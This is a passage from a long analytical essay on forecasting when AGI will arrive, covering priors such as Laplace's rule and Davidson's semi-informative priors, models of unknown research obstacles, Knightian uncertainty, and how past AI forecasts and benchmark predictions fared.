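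Benson-Tilsen answered that AI could learn more and more tasks without becoming more creative. He pressed Demski to say whether AGI could come quickly without creative AI, or whether AI was becoming creative. Demski said it was some of both. He thought language models were already slightly creative and would improve, and that automating routine research would leave people more time to think.

Benson-Tilsen doubted that extra time would help much. In his view, most people never have the kind of idea AGI requires, and a lucky person has one in a lifetime. Automation might speed up the search for such ideas, but probably by no more than a factor of two. If AI companies aren't looking for these ideas, it doesn't matter how quickly they do their present work. He gave that work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

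Demski asked why AI should depend on such rare ideas. In his experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of small improvements. AI researchers can also quickly test whether an idea works, which makes progress easier. Neither side had much evidence about how big the missing ideas are. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate doesn't settle the question, because Benson-Tilsen doubts whether this is progress towards AGI.

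They also disagreed about what rapid growth shows. Demski compared AI's abilities to water rising behind a dam of unknown height. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water was rising because a second dam, upstream, had been opened, and that this second dam was now fully open. He meant that language models had improved by absorbing a huge stock of human writing, and that companies could get this gain only once. METR's time horizon has kept growing since then, so using up the human text did not stop progress on software tasks. But Benson-Tilsen had said that there were other dams and that he didn't know when they would open. He predicted that progress would need new ideas, but never said that it would stop.

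Demski acknowledges that his own estimate is unstable. Benson-Tilsen said in the debate that Demski's probability of AGI by 2030 was 60%. Demski wrote that his median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

### Does ignorance mean later?

Benson-Tilsen concludes that an uninformed view implies "smeared out, aka 'long', timelines". But a wide distribution doesn't have to favor late dates. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI is between 1 and 100 years away. She could spread the probability evenly over those years, or she could treat each doubling of the wait as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years gets as much probability as 40 to 80 years.

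| How she spreads the probability | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the years | 4% | 9% | about 50 years |
| Evenly over doublings of the wait | 35% | 50% | 10 years |

Both rows describe somebody who claims to know almost nothing, yet their medians are 40 years apart, so ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one over the other. It is a reason against putting most of the probability in a short period. Neither row comes near Demski's 60% within five years, so he needs evidence to justify his figure. This was Benson-Tilsen's main point, and he said he would have disagreed with 15% too, but would have found it less strange.

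A reader of *Against AGI timelines* objected that "There is no default!", so somebody who gives AGI more than an 80% chance within ten years isn't overruling an agreed later date. The essay accepts that arguments for long timelines are just as sketchy. The reader is right that ignorance doesn't favour a late date, but he goes too far in suggesting that such a forecast need not be overconfident, since 80% within ten years is well above both rows of the table.

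Benson-Tilsen's own dates are late because he believes AI lacks important ideas, not because he allows for his own ignorance. His 2023 probabilities for AGI work out at roughly 0.2% to 0.8% a year for the first 10 to 15 years, rising to between 1.2% and 1.5% a year if it hasn't arrived by then. He explained that he had raised the early figure to allow for mistakes in his own model, which moved his forecast earlier. In a later, undated note, he wrote that he still believed basically all of the essay.

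The effect of allowing for unknown obstacles depends on the original forecast. Allowing for them moves the arrival date later if the model left obstacles out, but may mostly widen the range of dates if the forecast is based on a trend that already includes average delays. Even then, a rare and very large obstacle would add time.

Some sceptics confidently rule out AGI by a given date because they think necessary discoveries are missing. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, from April 2025, argues that AGI seems to need deep scientific breakthroughs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists some of the problems, including hierarchical planning, the ability to break a task such as making a sandwich into steps and sub-steps. It adds that nobody can easily predict how long basic science will take to solve them. If so, missing breakthroughs alone can't rule out success before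 2030. The first essay also relied on the claim that AI was improving slowly and incrementally, which METR's measurements since then have made hard to defend, at least for software.

### Probabilities without a sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and question whether anyone should rely on such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or her own judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

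Forecasting from past cases requires a *reference class*, a set of cases similar enough to the new one. A car insurer can look at the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it chooses. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from other agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that this case differs from the other examples only in degree.

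A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one will strike. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI, so they have to rely on judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it below 0.12%.

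The objection about past cases is weaker for arrival dates. Forecasters have no past human extinctions to learn from, but they have many past inventions, some of which took about as long as people expected. It is hard to choose which inventions to compare with AGI, since a comparison with the Moon landing gives a very different forecast from a comparison with the flying car.

The lack of a theory is an equally serious problem for dates. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts that assume AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, an assumption they consider far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even a forecaster who accepts the brain as a guide might allow for a 10,000-fold error in either direction. If computation grows fourfold a year, developers would need about 13 years to cross that range. The threshold on METR's chart has the same problem.

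Judgements about dates also vary widely, though less than judgements about extinction. Kokotajlo gives expert-level AI a 76% chance of arriving by January 2037. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance over a similar period. The estimates differ by a factor of about 8 to 25, partly because they have different targets.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they think forecasts may help companies make private decisions. But a government that stops people from releasing AI models openly owes those people reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. By that standard, a rough timeline could support training more safety inspectors, but a ban would need much stronger evidence.

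One of their arguments applies unchanged to arrival dates. No model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for "unknown unknowns" has to guess how much to allow. Halstead, for example, had to use his own judgment to decide how far to lower the probabilities from his group's model.

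## Can unknown obstacles be given probabilities?

Brendan Halstead cut his probability of an automated coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown unknowns. He had no formula for deciding to subtract ten points rather than thirty. Formulas for this kind of ignorance do exist. The simplest uses only the number of years people have tried and failed, while others require a guess at how many problems remain and how long each will take. They all produce definite probabilities, but it is hard to tell how much of each result comes from evidence and how much from the choices of the person who set up the calculation.

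### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The same rule works for something that has never happened. If the chance of success in each trial is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. After n failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and

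chance of success within m more trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 researchers had been trying for 70 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance (1.4%) of AGI in the next year and a 10/81 chance (about 12%) in the next ten. These estimates don't require identifying the obstacles, because 70 years of failure are evidence that the problem is hard even if we don't know why.

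The rule would have been far too optimistic in 1956. The scientists at Dartmouth would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. If they had counted months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Counting months makes little difference now (12.5% instead of 12.3%) because the long run of failures outweighs the choice of unit. But some of the initial optimism remains in the 12% estimate.

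### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to fix the rule. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not yet arrived.

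Davidson's main change was to let the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year of research. If this is 1/N, then in the simplest version of his framework

chance of success within m more years = m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. The next table applies the formula to 1956 and to 2026.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 10, after 70 failures |
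|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Davidson rejects the argument that AGI must be very unlikely soon because researchers have failed for so long. As the table shows, seventy years of failure should make an optimist much less optimistic but hardly affect somebody who already expected the work to take centuries. Anybody who gets a probability below 1% from this method got it almost entirely from what they believed before the first failure.

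Davidson preferred first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. He based them on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the report, gives 4% as the first-trial probability. But 4% is roughly what a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies for AGI by 2036.)

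Counting calendar years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also counted effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI. In another, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. A year in which computation grows by 10% contains about ten trials, and a year in which it quadruples contains about 139. Rapid growth therefore creates many chances of success in a short time, as in Carl Shulman's argument from inputs.

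For AGI by 2036, his central estimates were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. He combined the three methods, gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8%. More pessimistic inputs gave 1% and more optimistic ones 18%.

These figures date from 2021, and later events give reasons both to lower and to raise them. Davidson calculated that his central estimate for 2036 should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and it had not. But his central case also assumed that nobody would spend more than $1 billion on computation for a single AI system by 2036. That looks low now that OpenAI has lost $12.3 billion in a single quarter, though not all of that went on training one system. Faster growth in computation means more trials before 2036, and so a higher probability.

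More importantly, Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI already was and how fast it was improving, so his 8% is best read as what a person might have believed before looking at AI itself. He wrote that extrapolating the rate of progress is more useful than his method when people can measure what fraction of the way they have come. METR's chart came later, and people still dispute whether it measures progress towards AGI. Davidson later built a different kind of model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his Full Takeoff Model estimated how much computation AGI requires and how far AI would speed up its own development.

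### How many obstacles remain?

Davidson's basic formula treats one obstacle and ten obstacles the same. He also tested versions in which AGI has several independent parts. Surprisingly, adding parts raised his estimate for 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it rose from 4.2% for one part to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. He had kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same in each version, so adding parts moved probability from the early decades, which had already passed, to later ones. He also made no assumption about how many parts were still missing in 2020, so there might have been only one. He wrote that modelling uncertainty about the number of parts would perhaps be the most interesting extension.

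Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who expects AGI to need several new ideas, suggests a way to give unknown obstacles probabilities in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He would start with a mixture of *Erlang distributions*, each of which describes the total wait for several events that happen one after another, when each event has a constant chance of happening at any moment. He would then stretch the mixture to reflect how many people will be doing original research. He didn't work out such a model, but a small invented example shows how one behaves.

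Suppose k obstacles remain and researchers can only start on one after overcoming the one before. Each takes 3 years on average, though some take a few months and others a decade. AGI arrives within t years if at least k obstacles fall in that time, which has the probability

1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!], where x = t ÷ 3

Over ten years, x is 3.33. For k = 1, the bracket is 1, and the chance is 1 − e^(−3.33), or 96%. For k = 3, the bracket is 1 + 3.33 + 5.56, and the chance falls to 65%. The last two columns of the table cover the case where researchers can tackle all the obstacles at the same time.

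| Obstacles remaining | One after another: average wait | One after another: done within 10 years | In parallel: average wait | In parallel: done within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 96% | 3 years | 96% |
| 3 | 9 years | 65% | 5.5 years | 90% |
| 5 | 15 years | 24% | 7 years | 83% |
| 10 | 30 years | 0.2% | 9 years | 70% |
| Equal weight on all four | 14 years | 46% | 6 years | 85% |

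A forecaster who thinks the four numbers of obstacles are equally likely, and expects researchers to meet the obstacles one after another, gives AGI a 46% chance of arriving within ten years. The four numbers average just under five, but assuming exactly five obstacles gives only a 24% chance. The first figure is much higher because more than half of it comes from the possibility that only one obstacle is left. Somebody who is unsure how many obstacles remain should therefore not rely only on her best guess at the number, which in this example would roughly halve the estimated chance of early arrival.

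The result also depends heavily on the assumption that each obstacle takes three years on average. If the average were six years, the 46% would fall to 27%, and if it were eighteen months, the 46% would rise to 72%.

### One after another, or all at once

With five obstacles, the chance of finishing within ten years is 24% if researchers tackle them in sequence and 83% if they work on all five in parallel. The second figure is 0.964 to the fifth power, since each obstacle has a 96.4% chance of being overcome within ten years and all five must be. Researchers are more likely to overcome ten obstacles in parallel within ten years than three in sequence. A forecaster therefore learns as much from knowing whether the work is done in sequence or in parallel as from knowing how many obstacles there are.

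The 83% assumes that each obstacle has its own team, as good as the single team that would have worked through them in sequence. If one team of fixed size split up among the five obstacles and reassigned people whenever one was solved, it would still overcome one obstacle every three years on average, and its chance of success would again be 24%. Working in parallel saves time only if there are more people, or if the work involves waiting that extra people couldn't shorten, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish.

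AI companies have money for more teams, but they can't assign a team to an obstacle that nobody has noticed. Some obstacles only become visible after researchers have removed an earlier one. For example, nobody can find out why an AI system fails at year-long projects while it still fails at day-long ones. This is a good reason to expect unknown obstacles to come one after another more often than named ones do.

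This reason isn't conclusive, because people sometimes solve a problem before anybody knows that AGI depends on it. Mathematicians worked out much of probability theory long before anybody tried to build a learning machine. Somebody working on video games or brain scans today may already have overcome an obstacle that AI researchers will meet in 2030. The true figure for five unknown obstacles probably lies between 24% and 83%, which is a wide range for a model that fixes both the number of obstacles and their average duration.

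### Five years later

Now suppose five years pass and AGI doesn't arrive. The chance of waiting at least that long was 19% if one obstacle had remained, 77% if three had, 97% if five had and almost 100% if ten had. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies her original weights by these probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Obstacles at the start | Weight at the start | Weight after 5 years without AGI |
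|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 25% | 34% |

Her belief shifts towards larger numbers of obstacles, but her forecast for the following ten years barely changes, from 46% at the start to 47% now. She also expects researchers to have overcome some obstacles in the meantime, and the two effects nearly cancel. If she could see that nobody had overcome even one obstacle, she would learn nothing about k, because that delay is equally likely however many obstacles come after the first. She should instead doubt the average of three years.

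The ten-year chance stays level partly because she never considered more than ten obstacles. If she had also given equal weight to 30 obstacles, the chance would have started at 37% and fallen to 35% after five years without AGI and 30% after fifteen. The hazard rate in Kokotajlo's forecast falls in the later years for the same reason.

Davidson used the same logic to compare whole formulas. A forecaster who gave equal weight in 1956 to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should by 2020 have cut the weight on 1/10 to 7% and raised the weight on 1/1,000 to 56%. Reweighting the formulas this way lowered the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. Forecasters can therefore learn something about how hard a problem is from years of failure, but they learn it slowly, and only if they included the right possibility at the start.

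### Waiting times from history

The figure of three years per obstacle was invented. People have looked for better figures in the history of problems that nobody knew how to solve when they were posed, and mathematics has the best records. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports work by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and, where applicable, settled, and in 2020 they updated the list. They then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical research that also takes account of cases still waiting for an outcome, such as patients who are still alive or conjectures that are still open.

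The fraction of conjectures still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years, which the study's summary rounds to "about 100". At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year and a 5.8% chance within ten years. The average wait is 169 years, longer than the half-life because some conjectures stay open for so long. If AGI needed five discoveries of this kind in sequence, they would take more than 800 years on average.

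Few people would accept that figure, and Bergal lists several reasons for caution even about the half-life. Hard problems are more likely to become famous, which makes the waits look too long. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which makes the waits look too short. Data on very long waits is scarce, and most conjectures don't have rich companies trying to settle them. Davidson included conjectures among his reference classes, but thought they were the least informative.

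Past waiting times may no longer hold even for mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by a model called Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told the magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". If AI made mathematicians ten times faster at settling conjectures, the half-life would drop to about 12 years and the ten-year chance would rise to 45%. Three solved problems aren't enough to establish that this has happened, because Erdős posed a great many and AI may have solved the ones that suited it. But they are a good reason not to assume that a half-life measured up to 2020 will hold in the 2030s.

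The Median Group, a research group, counted the discoveries in AI itself. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the group's main assumption that AI progress depends on accumulating insights that make systems more capable without using more resources, and not on computing power alone. The group listed past insights that it thought were at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network from the 1990s that could remember earlier parts of a sequence. It fitted a straight line to the number of these insights since 1945 and assumed that new ones would keep coming at that rate.

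The user of the model then has to estimate what fraction of the necessary insights researchers already have. If researchers found 90% of them in the 75 years to 2020, the rest would take about 8 more years. If they found 60%, the rest would take 50 years, and if they found 10%, 675 years. The data show the pace of discovery quite well, but the forecast date depends mostly on the fraction, which the data don't contain.

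Instead of a single fraction, the user can choose a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that AGI needs more than x times the insights found so far is x^(−a). A lower a makes very large totals more likely. By 2050 researchers would have 1.4 times as many insights as in 2020, so the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 1.4^(−a). That is 29% if a is 1, almost exactly what Laplace's rule would give, and 8% if a is ¼.

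Epoch AI's review of timeline models lists the Median Group's results as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Setting *a* to about ¼ comes close to all of these figures, so they are consistent with one another. But the result depends heavily on *a*, since another value of *a* could have produced 29% by 2050 from the same history of insights.

According to the review, the steady pace may be too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up the search. When Epoch's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this one only 3%, Davidson's 28%, and Cotra's Bio Anchors, which is based on computing power, 50%. Epoch AI also found that models that ignore the details of current AI give much later dates than models that extrapolate computing power. Its explanation is that the very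 late dates probably correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

### Does the prior do all the work?

Critics of these models say that the numbers come from the *prior*, the assumptions the forecaster made before looking at any evidence. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that nobody can identify a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability, and called the result useless.

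The complaint about first trials is easy to answer, because a forecaster can ask how long such projects take instead of imagining a first trial. In the simplest version of Davidson's framework, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as an even chance of success within 299 years. But she still has to choose between 100, 300 and 1,000 years, with little evidence for any of them. Davidson admits that this input is both the most important and highly subjective. He also came to distrust priors chosen for their simplicity or symmetry, such as Laplace's, and recommends basing priors on several reference classes instead.

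The obstacle model has the same weakness. Giving equal weight to 1, 3, 5 and 10 obstacles is no more neutral than giving equal weight to every whole number up to some limit, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one limit over another. Researchers overcome 3⅓ obstacles in ten years on average, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 3⅓ divided by the limit. That is 33% with a limit of 10, 17% with a limit of 20 and 6.7% with a limit of 50, and it approaches zero as the limit grows.

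This is a serious objection to quoting 46%, or any other single figure from such a model, as if it were a measurement, but a weaker objection to modelling itself. Without the calculation, few people would have guessed that the order of the obstacles matters so much, or that uncertainty about their number makes early arrival more likely than the average number suggests. Both results hold for a wide range of priors. Some priors are also clearly worse than others, as Laplace's 91% for the decade after Dartmouth shows.

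The objection is also stronger for some unknown obstacles than for others. Farmer and Lafond could check their allowance for yearly shocks against thousands of cost forecasts, without knowing what any particular shock would be. So we can sometimes measure how often a kind of obstacle occurs even when we can't identify the next one. Data can largely correct a bad prior about ordinary setbacks on an established trend, but there is almost no data to correct a bad prior about a missing idea about intelligence.

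### Refusing to choose one distribution

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for odds. An insurer covering thousands of houses against fire faces risk, while an entrepreneur launching a product unlike any before it faces what economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*. The no-number view amounts to classing unknown obstacles as Knightian uncertainty.

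A forecaster who accepts this can still reason with *imprecise probability*, which uses a set of distributions instead of one. She includes every distribution that she can't reasonably rule out, and draws only the conclusions that hold for all of them. If she has no idea how likely each number of obstacles from 1 to 10 is, her chance of AGI within ten years is the whole range from 0.2% to 96%, rather than a single figure such as 46% or 33%.

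Such a range can still be enough to make a decision. In the earlier example of a government choosing whether to prepare, preparing had the lower expected loss if the chance of AGI within ten years was above 6.7%. If the obstacles must be overcome one after another, the chance is 12% with six obstacles and 5% with seven. A government that is sure no more than six remain should therefore prepare, even if it can't say which number is most likely. If a separate team could work on each obstacle in parallel, the government should prepare as long as it is sure that no more than 74 remain.

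If the government can't rule out seven, some distributions in its set favour preparing and others favour waiting. The cautious version of the theory then gives no recommendation. Another version compares each option's highest expected loss. The government's expected loss was 10 + 20p from preparing and 5 + 95p from waiting, where p is the chance of AGI within ten years. Both are highest at the top of the range, where p is 96.4%. The expected loss there is 29 units from preparing and 97 from waiting, so this version recommends preparing. But like minimax regret, it recommends almost any precaution with a small downside unless somebody first removes the far-fetched distributions.

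Removing them takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior. A forecaster who includes up to ten obstacles but not fifty is guessing that there aren't fifty. Imprecise probability also makes it hard to learn from evidence. After five years without AGI, the range for the following ten years is 3% to 96%, hardly narrower than before, because somebody who was certain of one obstacle still is. A forecaster who begins by ruling out almost nothing may still be unable to rule out much decades later.

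Defenders of ordinary probabilities reply that some forecasters routinely give usable numbers for events whose possible causes they can't fully list, such as the fall of a government or the collapse of a peace agreement. Epoch AI's review of timelines includes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen for their strong results on Metaculus and in contests. Eight of its members estimated when an AI system would be able to convince judges trying to expose it that it was a highly capable human with access to experts. Together they gave it a 28% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, though they clearly had no list of the remaining obstacles.

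Those numbers may not be accurate. Epoch AI describes Metaculus's general record as strong but its accuracy on long-term questions about AI as unclear. Samotsvety's accuracy on such questions must be unclear too, since the team was chosen partly for its success on Metaculus. Its 60% for 2050 is also more than five times the 11% that Epoch lists for Davidson's model, although part of the gap comes from different targets and from information that Davidson chose to leave out.

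But the claim that no probability can be given also needs an argument. A physicist can show that tiny errors in measuring a pinball's position grow with every bounce until its path becomes unpredictable, and can estimate how many bounces that takes. Nobody has produced a comparable calculation for AGI. Without one, our inability to list the obstacles is a good reason to give a wide range of probabilities and be quite wary of any single number in it, but not to treat 5% and 95% as equally reasonable.

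## What has happened to past dates and to the obstacles that were named?

Computer scientists have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of the predicted dates that have passed were too early. Forecasts made in the past two years about particular milestones have more often been too late. AI systems have also passed several tests that seemed to show what they lacked, in each case within months.

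### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

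The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. Just over a third of the forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, in line with the old joke that it is always 20 years away. Of the 55 forecasts for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die, only 12 put AI within five years of that date. This contradicts another joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

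The study's most quoted finding was that experts' forecasts looked just like everybody else's. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data never recorded who was an expert. One column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, and somebody had apparently read it as a list of experts. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the forecasts by group:

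| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. They may know more about the subject, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that choosing forecasters from this optimistic group moves the median forecast about two decades earlier.

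Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012. Their dates were about as far ahead as those in the other forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts contained the same errors. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because a forecast could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1980 for 2040 might be just as bad, but nobody could count it as a failure yet.

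Always saying "20 years" can be rational. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the median arrival date 20 years away. If that had been the true chance since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, there would have been about a 9% chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI. The long wait therefore suggests that 3.4% was too high, but doesn't rule it out.

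Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for distrusting the dates. People forecast well when they make similar judgements often and soon find out whether they were right, and AI forecasters could do neither. They also distinguished *grind*, meaning lots of hard work and money, from *insight*, meaning new and unexpected ideas, which is harder to predict. Video games mostly take grind, and they often come out late but seldom extremely late. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem, takes insight, and mathematicians hardly ever try to say when somebody will do it. Many forecasters in the database assumed that AI would arrive when computers matched some property of the brain, without showing that no insight was needed.

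Experts have also been too cautious. Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018) reports that before DeepMind's AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, the consensus was that a program able to beat a human champion was at least five to ten years away.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels working in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened, and some companies gave up, including General Motors' Cruise.

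Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2026 it was carrying passengers in several American cities. Anyone who predicted a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 was therefore right, but a prediction that they would be almost everywhere by then would still be unfulfilled in 2026.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on driving from 2017 to 2022, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that driverless cars were still "nowhere near done". He noted that companies had few on the road and that people in remote centres helped more than passengers might expect. In his experience, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. By that estimate, a car that completes nine trips in ten has had only a quarter of the work needed to reach one failure in 10,000.

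Unknown obstacles explain only part of this delay. Engineers knew that roads produce strange situations, but badly underestimated how much work it would take to handle them. A forecaster can therefore be wrong by years even after correctly naming the main obstacle. The comparison with driving also makes METR's 50% time horizon look less impressive for work where mistakes have serious consequences, though a failed coding task usually does much less harm than a crash, and a programmer can run it again.

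### How recent forecasts have done

Forecasts for the next year or two are much easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had estimated how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
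|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

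The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. Those who expected AGI before 2030 were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those who gave later dates, though the difference could be chance. So we can't use people's accuracy on next year's test scores to decide whose AGI date to believe.

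Faulty tests may explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score 84%, so skill alone may not have been enough to reach the forecast of 88%. No forecaster had allowed for this obstacle, which delayed the score but did not slow AI progress.

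*AI 2027* contained many checkable predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the measurable ones was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising this to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

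Results on individual measures were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. By the group's own account, the lead among the top American companies was at most two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario.

The group graded its own predictions and had to choose which ones to count. Seven of the 15 in the February grading concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop them dominating the result. In August it dropped the mid-2025 test predictions, where progress had been slow, and some older ones about computing power, so part of the rise to 70–90% may come from the different selection. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors gave another reason in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Valuation had been moving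 at 44% of the predicted speed in the first grading and was now about on trend. Some parts of the scenario for mid-2026 didn't happen. China had not merged its AI projects under the state, and American companies were less secure than predicted.

In 2025 the group's model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, but Eli Lifland moved his own median later, to 2030, because of unknown unknowns. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later, his whole group thought that a superhuman AI researcher, a higher bar, would probably arrive during 2027. If they are right, Lifland moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

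Expert panels have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The forecasts presumably refer to the hard problems, because PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that the first models tested already scored 53% on medium problems and 0% on hard ones. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

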